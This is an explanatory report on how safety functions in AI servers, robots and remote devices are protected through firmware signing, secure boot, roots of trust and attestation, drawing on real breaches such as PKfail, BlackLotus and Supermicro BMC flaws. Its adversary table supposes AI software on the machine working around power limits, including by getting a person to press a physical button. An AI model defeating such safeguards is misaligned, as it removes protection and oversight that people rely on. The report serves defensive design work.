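# Tamper resistance and protected recovery for safety functions in AI hardware and firmware

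## Safety functions, firmware and the people who might tamper with them

Machines that run artificial intelligence have functions that limit or stop them. A server in a data centre caps the power its chips may draw, and a warehouse robot has a button that halts its motors. Other devices restart themselves when their software hangs, or refuse to work without a valid licence. Tamper resistance means the measures that keep people and programs from altering such functions without permission. Protected recovery means the measures that return a device to a trustworthy state after those defences have failed. Much of the knowledge about both comes from ordinary computers and industrial machinery, and AI hardware that uses the same methods has the same weaknesses.

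Here, a safety function keeps a system within limits or brings it to a safe state, meaning the condition the system should enter when the function acts or fails. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a narrower legal definition, which covers a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and "which, if it fails, could result in an increase of that risk". Tampering is therefore dangerous even when the tamperer intends no accident, because disabling the function removes protection against an existing hazard. The Regulation applies to machinery and leaves information technology equipment to other EU directives, so it binds the maker of a robot but not the maker of a server. Its rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

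### Three machines

An accelerator server is a computer built around chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). It may have a power limit, a cap in watts that stops it from overheating or overloading the building's supply. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer next to the main processor, lets administrators switch the server on or off, reset it and replace its firmware remotely. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and keep working when the server is shut down. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) lists reading temperatures and voltages and upgrading the start-up firmware among their everyday uses. Depending on the design, the power limit may be in the GPU, the power supply, the BMC or an operating system setting.

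The second machine is a mobile robot with an emergency stop. European law requires the stop to halt the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and to work in every operating mode. The stop command holds until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it only permits a restart, so the robot stays still until a person starts it again. The Regulation also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

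The third is an unattended remote device, such as a controller at a pumping station or a camera post that runs a recognition model. Its safety function may be a watchdog timer, which restarts the device when its software stops responding, or a relay that disconnects equipment when a fault occurs. Technicians maintain it over a network because visits are slow and expensive.

Attackers targeted such devices in Poland on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, described the attack a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers used the network to reach controllers at unstaffed substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. They used the controllers' own maintenance functions, including firmware update and factory reset, to disable them. The farms kept generating power, but the grid operators could no longer communicate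 with them or control them remotely. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, and the relays could not restart. These were industrial controllers, not AI devices, but an AI device at such a site would also depend on remote maintenance.

### Firmware and the places that hold it

All three machines run on firmware. The definition in NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is software that gives low-level control of hardware and sits in memory that keeps its contents without power. One computer holds a lot of it. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, puts the number of programmable microcontrollers in a system at tens or hundreds, and his list of parts that may carry their own firmware runs from GPUs and network cards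 to power supplies and fans. (His text is the public draft of NIST Special Publication 800-193, which the final version replaced in May 2018.)

Where a designer stores firmware and settings determines who can change them later. The contents of read-only memory (ROM) are set at the chip factory, and nobody can alter them afterwards, whether to tamper with them or to fix a bug. Flash memory also keeps its contents without power, but it can be rewritten. Most firmware is stored there for that reason, and any program that gains write access to the flash chip can replace its contents. A fuse is a single bit on the chip that the maker can write once and nobody can reset. Fuses suit small pieces of information that must not change during the life of the device, such as which key signs its firmware.

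A latch is a hardware lock that software can close but only a reset can open. Start-up code can check the flash and then close a latch that blocks writes to it. A hostile program that later takes control of the machine cannot write to the flash. The next reset opens the latch, but the start-up code then runs again before anything else.

A power limit may be a number in a table of settings rather than code. Regenscheid calls the settings and policies that must be valid for a device to stay secure "critical data", and he warns that some of them are hard to protect strongly because designers expect operating systems and drivers to have access to them. An attacker can also submit a well-formed but wrong change through the official settings interface. The maker of the accelerator server could therefore protect the GPU's firmware perfectly and still leave the limit open to anyone who can issue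 the command that sets it.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Devices recognise genuine firmware with two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash function *H*, which turns a file *m* of any length into a short string *H(m)*, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to construct a file that matches a given hash. A device can therefore check a firmware image of many megabytes by hashing it and comparing the result with 32 trusted bytes it has stored. But each new version of the firmware has a different hash, so the device would need new trusted bytes for every update.

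A digital signature removes that drawback. The vendor holds a private key *sk* and puts the matching public key *pk* in every device. To release firmware *m*, the vendor computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*) and ships it with the file. The device computes Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*) and accepts the file only if the result is true. Because the public key cannot produce signatures, reading every byte out of the device does not let someone sign firmware. Some designs save space by storing only a hash of the public key. The update then includes the full key, as Regenscheid explains, and the device compares the key's hash with the stored one before using the key.

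A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The file may still be faulty or out of date, and the owner may not want it. Regenscheid calls an update authentic if it comes unaltered from its source, typically the manufacturer, and authorised if someone entitled to permit its installation, typically the owner, has done so. The vendor makes the device and signs its firmware, the owner holds title to it, and the operator runs it day to day. One company may fill all three roles, or they may be split among companies with opposed interests.

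The code or circuitry that checks a signature could itself have been altered, and so could anything that checks the checker. This chain of checks ends at a root of trust, the first component in a security process. Users have to trust it because, by Regenscheid's definition, nothing can detect its misbehaviour. Any test of the root would run later, on a machine the root has already prepared. NIST's *Roots of Trust* explains that many designers put the root in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with it. Regenscheid adds that vendors either make the root unchangeable or verify every change to it.

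A chain of trust starts at the root, and each component checks the next before handing over control. In the robot, code in ROM might check the boot loader, which checks the motion-control firmware, which checks the file that holds the speed limits. In secure boot, a failed check stops the start-up. An attacker who subverts the boot loader can make it approve anything that follows, so the speed limits are only as secure as the weakest component in the chain.

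One machine often needs several chains of trust because components such as the disk controller and the main processor run separate firmware. A component too simple to have its own root of trust can rely on another component's. For example, a power supply might rely on the BMC's. Regenscheid requires the supporting component to meet the guidelines itself for any functions it provides to others. If an attacker takes over that component, the parts that depend on it also lose their protection.

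### Six adversaries

The same lock can be strong against one adversary and useless against another. The table sorts them by reach and motive.

| Adversary | What it can touch | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | Whatever answers on the network: login pages, update services, the BMC. No buttons, ports or chips | Control, ransom or damage |
| AI software running on the machine | Files, settings, drivers and tools within its permissions, and the BMC if a route to it is open. No buttons | Possibly nothing to do with the limit itself, which may merely stand between the software and the end of its task |
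| Operator or owner who wants the limit gone | Administrator passwords, the hardware, and as much time as the job takes | More output, fewer stops, or escape from a licence or an agreement, with the machine still working |
| Thief with physical access | Ports, flash chips and circuit board, but usually no passwords | Resale, or the data and keys inside |
| Vendor insider | Signing keys, source code and factory settings, and through them every device of a model | Money, revenge, or relief from someone else's pressure |
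| State | Any of the above, through theft, purchase or coercion, and the supply chain | Espionage, sabotage, or leverage over a rival |

The BMC is an obvious target for a remote attacker. The US NSA has warned that attackers can use its firmware to "remotely control a critical server while bypassing traditional security tools". Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that they could also turn off secure boot and the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys and records of what the machine has started.

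State attackers do not always need advanced methods. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that analysts link the Polish attacks to a Russia-linked group known as Berserk Bear, among other names. Many of the devices disabled in the attacks still had their default passwords. A vendor insider does not need a password. Regenscheid considers what happens if someone steals and publishes a private key. Anyone who has the key can sign firmware that damages devices or carries malware, and the devices will accept it as genuine. He concludes that any use of signatures needs a way to recover from the loss of a key.

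The owner is the hardest adversary to fit into conventional computer security. NIST's draft lets the owner authorise updates, which is sensible as long as the owner wants the safety function to work. But a robot's owner who finds the emergency stop too sensitive, or a data-centre company that has promised a regulator to respect a power limit, can authorise an update and has a reason to remove the restriction. Requiring a button press on the machine's case keeps out remote attackers, and also AI software unless it can get a person to press the button. It doesn't stop the owner, who can walk up to the machine and press it.

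### Protection, detection and recovery

Regenscheid bases the draft guidelines on three principles. Protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, for instance by admitting only authentic updates. Detection identifies when they have been corrupted. Recovery restores them to a state of integrity, either after corruption is detected or when an authorised person forces it. The abstract of the final version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), keeps the same three aims. The guidelines include detection and recovery because protection may be imperfect, or impractical on some kinds of device.

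Detection can be slow and incomplete. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* concerns another Polish heat and power plant, where investigators established that what might have passed for an unexplained failure was an attack. They traced the activity to one controller, but it was so badly damaged that a laboratory could recover no data from it. In August, CERT Polska (2026) reported that the investigation had lasted more than three months.

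The draft then grades whole systems by what their critical devices can do, meaning the devices a system needs in order to work again.

- **Protected**: every critical device meets the guidelines on protection, but it "may not fully offer" a way to restore its firmware or data.
- **Recoverable**: every critical device can detect corruption and recover from it. It need not meet the guidelines on protection.
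- **Resilient**: every critical device meets all the guidelines. Regenscheid calls this the desired end-state.

A device can therefore count as Protected and be impossible to repair. Suppose the maker of the remote device has protected it properly. The first code sits in ROM, fuses hold the hash of the vendor's key, and the device starts only firmware that the vendor has signed. To save money, the maker left out a second flash chip for a spare copy, and it closed the repair port because attackers could use it. Then the power fails halfway through a genuine update. The flash now holds half an image whose signature does not verify, so the start-up code, as designed, does not run it. No program is left running that could receive a new copy over the network, and a technician who drives out with the correct signed file has no way to load it.

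Regenscheid allows a Protected device that detects corruption to alert an administrator, or to stop so that the administrator can attempt a manual repair. But the administrator cannot repair this device without sending the hardware back to its maker. One such device can disable a whole system if the system cannot start without it.

An attacker can change a device that is Recoverable but not Protected, and the change lasts until the device restores itself. A server that exceeds its power limit for a minute may come to no harm, but a robot without a working emergency stop for that long can injure someone.

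Restoring a port, a spare copy of the firmware or a remote repair service makes an unrepairable device repairable, but each also gives attackers a possible way in. An interface that can write correct firmware into a device can also write firmware that lacks the safety function, unless a separate check blocks it. Supermicro's guide recommends the BMC for maintenance but also warns that it is a networked computer open to attack. Regenscheid's draft allows a physically present person to repair a device that ordinary updates cannot reach, and acknowledges that rogue administrators can abuse the same route. Some of the Polish controllers could have checked signatures on new firmware, but nobody had switched the feature on. Switching it on might not have been enough, because attackers could bypass the check through a flaw that the vendor fixed only in a later version.

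European machinery law requires manufacturers to prevent operators, and the machine itself while it learns, from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy, it must also be possible "at all times" to correct it so that it stays safe. The maker of an AI-driven robot has to meet both requirements in one design, and the clause on correction does not specify who may make the corrections.

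## Secure boot: refusing to start unapproved code

A device can most easily enforce a rule about its own code at startup, before any program that might break the rule is running. Secure boot checks the signature on each stage of the startup code and blocks any stage whose signature does not verify. An attacker with write access to a robot's flash chip can still overwrite the firmware that contains the speed limit, but the altered firmware will fail the check at the next start and the robot will not run it.

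### From reset to running code

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* sets out the usual sequence for BlueField, a family of processors that sit on network cards in servers. Fuses on the chip hold *h*, the hash of a public key that belongs to NVIDIA. Every start then goes as follows:

1. The chip comes out of reset and runs code in ROM.
2. The ROM code reads a public key *pk* from outside the chip, hashes it and compares the result with *h*.
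3. If the two match, the ROM code loads the first piece of firmware *m* and uses *pk* to check its signature *s*.
4. If the signature verifies, the ROM code passes control to *m*, which checks the next stage in the same way before passing control on.

The firmware therefore runs only if *H(pk)* = *h* and Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*) is true. Without the comparison in step 2, attackers could sign their firmware with their own key pair, supply the matching public key and pass the signature check. *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* explains how OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, prevents this. OpenTitan firmware files include a public key so that developers can check a file on their own computers, but the chip accepts only keys stored in its write-once memory.

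When a check fails, a BlueField chip halts or enters a special state. A halt takes a server out of service, but it could leave a robot's motors in an unsafe state, because the code that normally makes them safe may be the code that failed the check. The robot therefore needs a simpler safeguard, such as a brake that engages when power is lost.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, requires the first boot stage to be immutable and to authenticate the next. Any bug in the first stage is then permanent too, so designers keep the ROM small. Some versions of OpenTitan can patch the ROM in the field, but OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* reserves this for rare critical bugs and advises chip designers not to rely on it.

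### The many chains of an accelerator server

An accelerator server goes through this sequence many times, on different processors. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists at least fourteen kinds of component with their own firmware in one server model, including the BMC, the host's start-up firmware, the GPUs, the switches that connect them and the power supplies. The BMC, the start-up firmware and the GPU tray each have an external root of trust, a separate security chip with its own firmware.

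On the host processor, secure boot uses UEFI, the standard for start-up firmware on PCs and servers. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the motherboard stores a set of certificates, often supplied by operating system vendors. The UEFI firmware checks the operating system's boot loader against them and halts if the loader is unsigned or its certificate has been withdrawn. The boot loader then loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, which must also pass a check, and the kernel checks the drivers.

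The GPU has its own secure boot chain, independent of the host's. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this chain for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, starts from its own ROM as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its secure boot before the host loads a driver. The driver then sends the FSP a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware, which verifies and loads the program that manages the GPU. A hostile driver can send the wrong file or none, but it cannot make the FSP accept the wrong file.

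The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the FSP must also have some way to recognise NVIDIA's key. The kernel documentation does not describe this check, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, which implies that the check exists. On H100 boards with an external root of trust, that chip comes before the FSP in the chain, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*). AMD also advertises secure boot for its MI350 accelerators, in a brochure that does not describe the boot sequence.

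The BMC has another chain. Its firmware ships as one large signed image, which the boot loader checks as a whole, according to a conference programme from the CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-source hardware group. To change even one small part, a maker has to sign the whole image again.

Which of these chains protects the power limit depends on where the designer put the limit. If the BMC enforces it, the GPU's chain does nothing to protect it, however strong that chain is. One chain can also block maintenance of another. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes technicians who could not update the external root of trust for the H100 GPUs in one server model. The update tool needed direct access to attached devices, which the host's Linux kernel restricted because the host had started with secure boot on. Dell's remedy was to disable secure boot on the host.

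### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Outsiders cannot inspect most vendors' boot code, but two open-source projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, publish both their boot code and the design of the hardware that runs it. Caliptra is a block that chip makers build into larger chips such as processors or accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded it in 2022, and according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), they settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

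The ROM specification for version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a sequence with several more steps than BlueField's. The fuse holds a hash of two lists of keys instead of a hash of one key. One list is for a conventional signature algorithm and the other is for an algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers. The ROM hashes the lists, compares the result with the fuse, and checks that the key in use is on a list and that the vendor has not revoked it. It also checks the owner's public keys against a separate stored hash.

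The vendor and the owner both sign a short header, which is the only signed part of the firmware file. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each firmware image. Anyone who alters an image must also change its hash in the table and the table's hash in the header, which invalidates both signatures. The ROM can therefore verify all the firmware by checking the signatures on the header and computing the hashes.

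If firmware needs signatures from both the owner and the vendor, neither can install a new version alone, so the owner cannot remove a limit unless the vendor signs the change.

In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the "silicon creator", who set up the chip at manufacture, signs the stage that follows the ROM, and the current owner signs everything after that. The owner cannot change the creator's stage, so someone who buys a used device has to trust the creator but not the previous owner. The owner could not change a power limit in the creator's stage but could replace one in any later stage.

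OpenTitan also keeps two copies of the creator's stage, and the ROM tries the other if the preferred copy fails its check. The remote device that could not be repaired after an interrupted update had no second copy.

The two projects are at different stages of reaching real products. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that laptops with the OpenTitan chip, made by Nuvoton, were on sale. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* names the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version as the first. Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later in 2026. Its servers already use an earlier Google security chip, which Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes as their hardware root of trust. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute and the project's testing partner, reports in *Independent evaluation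 of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it evaluated the silicon with server use in mind.

The evidence that chips use Caliptra consists of commitments. The version 2.0 specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, claims "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but names no product. NVIDIA helped found the project, yet the documents on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs describe the company's own FSP. A maker's support for the project therefore doesn't establish that a given accelerator contains Caliptra.

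### Authentic, free of flaws, still unmodified

A successful secure boot supports only the claim that the code was authentic when the device loaded it, although people often take it to mean that the code also has no flaws and will stay unchanged.

Signed code can still contain bugs, including in the part that checks other files. The flaws in embedded processors that AMD (2025) listed in August include a boot loader that failed to validate firmware images read from flash. An attacker who already had high privileges on the machine could use this flaw to crash the system. AMD rated it a modest 4.7 out of 10, but other parts of the system rely on the boot loader to detect bad files.

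Other protections are needed to keep code unmodified after it starts. Caliptra's ROM locks the memory that holds the verified instructions, and Nertney and Mandakolathur report that hardware in NVIDIA's GPUs prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. They conclude that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". That may be true of the firmware's bytes, but an attacker could still exploit a bug in the firmware to make the GPU misbehave without changing those bytes.

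Without such locks, a change in memory can go unnoticed until the next start, which for a busy server may be months away. Even a restart may not reveal it. Caliptra's ROM does not validate the firmware again after a warm reset, which restarts the processor without clearing its memory. Only a cold reset repeats the whole sequence. *Asset*, part of a threat analysis for UEFI firmware, advises copying a new image into protected memory before checking it, so that an attacker cannot swap the file between the check and its use.

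Secure boot may not check settings. NVIDIA's GPUs have an interface, run by the FSP, that changes the device's configuration without a firmware update. The Linux kernel documentation calls these settings "knobs" and gives examples such as memory error correction and the mode that keeps data confidential during processing. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value that applies from later starts. If a maker stored a power limit in a similar way, changing it would not invalidate any signature.

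Secure boot usually doesn't cover model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Ordinary software loads them after the operating system has started, and none of the boot sequences above hashes them. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on enforcing rules about AI through hardware, contrasts signed firmware with software, which anyone in control of the machine can easily modify or replace. If a robot learned during training to move slowly near people, that behavior is stored in the weights, and someone can replace them without changing the firmware. A speed limit in the motion-control firmware would still apply to the new model.

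### Four failures

None of the best-documented failures of secure boot involved breaking a signature algorithm. One of them, PKfail, involved test keys left in shipped products. In UEFI secure boot, whoever holds the private half of the platform key can change the list of approved signers. AMI, which supplies start-up firmware to many computer makers, included a test platform key marked "DO NOT TRUST" and expected them to replace it. Many did not, and the private half of one such key later turned up in a public code repository. The security company Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 and found test keys in more than 800 products, from makers that included Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro. An attacker with administrator rights on a machine that used the leaked key could approve malware as a legitimate boot loader.

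OpenTitan's design guards against this mistake by marking every key as a test, development or production key. A chip in its production state will not start firmware signed with a test key, so a maker who forgot to replace one would find out in the factory. Caliptra has a similar hazard, a "fake ROM" for simulation that can skip firmware verification to save time. In production mode, the fake ROM works only if a particular enable bit is set.

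BlackLotus is malware that takes control before Windows starts. In March 2023, the security company ESET showed that it worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with secure boot on. Attackers needed administrator rights or physical access to install an old Windows boot loader with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old file still had a valid signature and machines had no instruction to reject it. ESET found only a few samples, so the number of victims is unknown, but a very large number of machines were exposed because most PCs accept Microsoft's signature. After fixing a signed program, the vendor must therefore also stop devices from accepting the old version.

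LogoFAIL is a set of memory errors in the code that firmware uses to decode the maker's logo, which many computers show while they start. Binarly reported in December 2023 that firmware from AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, the main independent suppliers, contained these errors. An attacker could use a specially made logo to take control of start-up after the firmware had passed its signature check. Hundreds of computer models were vulnerable. The attacker had to be able to replace the logo, which an administrator could do on many machines because no signature covered it. Many Dell machines were protected because their hardware check also covered the logo. Any file that early firmware reads, such as a table of limits, could create the same kind of vulnerability.

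The Supermicro case is closest to AI hardware, since the company's boards are common in accelerator servers. Before a Supermicro BMC installs new firmware, it hashes parts of the image and checks a signature on the result. The image supplied the list of parts to hash, so an altered image could supply a list that hid the alteration. Supermicro fixed one such flaw in January 2025. Binarly reported in September 2025 that attackers could bypass the fix, and that a second, similar flaw also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust. The attacks required administrator access to the BMC and let the attacker install firmware that survived restarts. The public vulnerability records list one motherboard model for each of the two newer flaws. More models are probably affected, because makers reuse BMC code across boards.

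AI tools are likely to help people find more flaws of this sort. In March 2025, Microsoft reported that its researchers had found 20 vulnerabilities in three open-source boot loaders with help from its Security Copilot assistant. Eleven were in GRUB2, which starts most Linux servers, and the rest were in U-Boot and Barebox, which are common in embedded devices. The maintainers fixed them before Microsoft published its report. But attackers can still exploit any signed copy of a flawed boot loader that devices accept, as BlackLotus did.

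### Trusting the signer

Critics object that secure boot only moves trust from the device to whoever signs its firmware. The device runs whatever the key holder approves, including a faulty update or one that a government has demanded. PKfail shows how far the damage can spread when one private key protects many products. The signer can also block improvements. Petrie and Aarne note that adding a new safeguard to existing accelerators through firmware would probably require substantial help from the chip designers, because the chips accept only signed changes.

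Defenders of secure boot reply that the key holder has much less to guard. Without secure boot, the operator of 10,000 servers has to keep attackers away from 10,000 sets of flash chips and from every account and tool that can write to them. Secure boot means that an attacker who can write to a flash chip still needs the private key, a flaw in the checking code or a physical attack on the chip. The vendor can keep the private key in one guarded place that few people can access.

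Suppose that without secure boot an attacker compromises each of *N* devices with probability *p*, so the expected number of compromised devices is *pN*. With secure boot and one shared key, which leaks with probability *q*, the expected number is *qN*, ignoring flaws in the checking code. Secure boot is better on average whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, and for a well-kept key it should be much smaller. But a leaked key lets an attacker compromise every device at once. For a safety function, the average can therefore understate the harm, because a company can cope more easily with a few robots that ignore their speed limits than with its entire fleet doing so on the same day.

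Splitting the signing authority reduces the risk from stolen keys. Where Caliptra requires signatures from both the vendor and the owner, a thief needs a key from each. But either party can then block an urgent repair by refusing to sign or by going out of business.

OpenTitan lets a new owner take over the chip and move away from joint signing, which Google counts as an advantage because it gives the owner "full control" of its update schedule. This suits a company that fears its supplier, but not a regulator relying on a data-centre company's promise to limit power, because the company could then sign firmware that lacks the limit. Secure boot would start that firmware, and it doesn't send the regulator any evidence of which version is running.

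## Attestation: proving to someone else what is running

A regulator who relies on a data-centre company's promise to limit power needs to know which firmware the servers are running, and the company may have a reason to lie about it. Measured boot and remote attestation let the regulator get evidence from the servers instead. In measured boot, each stage of the start-up code hashes the next stage and records the hash before running it. In remote attestation, the device signs that record and sends it to someone else, who decides what to do about it. Secure boot is a separate mechanism that blocks code that fails a check.

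A machine can combine secure boot, measured boot and attestation. ACM Queue describes the start-up of NVIDIA's H100 GPU as "secure and measured boot", after which the GPU produces a signed report of the measurements. A robot with measured boot alone would start altered motion-control firmware and move as fast as that firmware allowed. It would record the change, but the record would help only if somebody read it.

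Secure boot accepts signed firmware even if it has known flaws, and it may not check settings. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that NVIDIA's GPUs make up for this by producing a signed report of firmware versions and security settings that an outsider can check.

### Recording what starts

The record has to be somewhere that later software cannot rewrite it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has special registers for this purpose. Software cannot write a value of its own choice into one of them. It can only submit a measurement, usually the hash of a component, and the chip then computes

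new value = *H*(old value || measurement)

where || means joining two strings end to end. A reset returns the register to a fixed starting value, commonly zero.

Suppose a robot starts boot loader *A* and then motion-control firmware *B*, whose hashes are *a* and *b*. The register goes from 0 to *r*₁ = *H*(0 || *a*), and then to *r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ || *b*). Altering *A* changes both *r*₁ and *r*₂, while altering *B* changes only *r*₂. Starting *B* first also changes the final value, to *H*(*H*(0 || *b*) || *a*).

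Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, but simple arithmetic shows the same pattern. In this example, *H* multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. We set *a* to 20 and *b* to 45.

| What the robot starts | Measurements | Register after the first | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, then *B* | 20, 45 | 20 | 4 |
| Altered *A*, then *B* | 21, 45 | 21 | 7 |
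| *A*, then altered *B* | 20, 46 | 20 | 5 |
| *B*, then *A* | 45, 20 | 45 | 54 |

The toy rule gives no security, because anyone can find other measurements that end at 4, such as 21 followed by 42. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to do that.

An altered boot loader cannot hide its own presence, because the preceding code recorded its hash before starting it. The boot loader can add entries to the register but cannot remove any. A reset would clear the register, but the start-up code would then measure the altered boot loader again. This protection depends on the component that takes the first measurement. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a TPM does not collect measurements itself and relies on another component to supply them. The first code to run is a root of trust, because an attacker who controlled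 it could submit the hash of the genuine boot loader and then start a different one.

A server may record dozens of components, and the final register value doesn't show which of them changed. From that value alone, a routine update to one component would look the same as an attack. The start-up code therefore also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement in order. The log can be in ordinary memory, where an attacker can edit it, so a verifier checks it by replaying it. Starting from zero, the verifier applies the formula to each entry in turn and compares the result with the register value that the device has signed. An edited log gives the wrong result, so if the values match, the verifier can trust the list and examine it entry by entry.

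### One exchange

When a verifier wants to know what an accelerator server is running, the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a nonce *n*, a random number that it has not used before, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's security chip takes the register value *r* and computes *s* = Sign(*ak*, *H*(*n* || *r*)), where *ak* is a private attestation key that stays inside the chip. This signed statement is a quote. The server returns it with the event log and a chain of certificates.
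3. The verifier checks the certificates. Each one vouches for the key that signed the next, from the vendor's root key down to the public half of *ak*. The verifier must already have a trustworthy copy of the root certificate.
4. The verifier uses the public key to check *s*, and confirms that the quote contains the nonce it sent.
5. It replays the log and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements of versions it knows.
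6. It applies a policy and decides. It might accept the server, reject it, or accept it on condition that the operator updates the firmware within a week.

Without the nonce, the data-centre company could save a good quote, install firmware without the power limit, and send the old quote whenever the regulator asked. The nonce proves that the chip signed the quote after the verifier sent the request, but the measurements in it may be older. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated the values long before it signed them, for instance at start-up. They describe two other ways to date a quote: a signed timestamp, which requires a clock the verifier can trust, and an identifier that a central service sends to everyone at intervals. With the identifier, each verifier no longer has to keep track of its own nonces, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old evidence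 pass as current.

The RATS architecture, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, names the parties in such an exchange. The document is informational, not an internet standard, and prescribes no message format. The table applies the architecture's seven roles to the power limit.

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The accelerator server |
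| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | A testing company |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip vendor, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to compare against | The firmware vendor |
| Verifier owner | Sets the policy for judging evidence | The regulator, or the data-centre company |
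| Relying party owner | Sets the policy for acting on results | The regulator |

One organisation can fill several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose of attestation. If the data-centre company owned the verifier, it could add its own firmware, without the limits, to the list of accepted versions. Every server would then pass with valid signatures.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the device gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when many parties need the same answer, but the signed result can go out of date while the device holds it, so verifiers usually need to give it an expiry time.

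### DICE for small devices

A camera post or a pump controller may be too cheap to include a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs much less hardware, just a 256-bit secret unique to the device and a latch to block access to it. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues) explains how it works.

At each start, trusted early code reads the secret *K* and closes the latch so that later software cannot read *K*. It then derives two key pairs. The DeviceID pair depends only on *K* and stays the same for the life of the device. The Alias pair depends on *K* and the hash of the firmware, *H(m)*, so any change to the firmware produces a new pair. The early code uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate that contains the Alias public key and *H(m)*. It then erases *K* and the DeviceID private key from working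 memory, gives the Alias private key and its certificate to the firmware, and starts the firmware. To attest, the firmware signs the verifier's nonce with the Alias private key.

Altered firmware can also sign nonces, but its certificate contains the altered firmware's hash, which the verifier will not find among the reference values. Nor can the altered firmware derive the genuine version's Alias key, because the latch blocks access to *K*. DICE does not help if an attacker takes over genuine firmware while it is running. The attacker can then access the Alias private key, and the certificate still identifies the firmware as genuine. Updating the firmware to fix the flaw changes *H(m)* and therefore the key, but a verifier that still accepts the old hash will also accept the stolen key.

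### Attesting an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA developed attestation for its GPUs as part of confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on someone else's machine without exposing their data to its operator. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read, and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attesting a single Blackwell GPU takes the same steps as attesting a Hopper one.

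The process starts with a private key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates from NVIDIA's root to the GPU's attestation key. The verifier gets two from the GPU and the other three from the driver, the program through which the host controls the GPU. The verifier then replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. As in DICE, the attestation key depends on what the GPU measures as it starts, including its security fuses.

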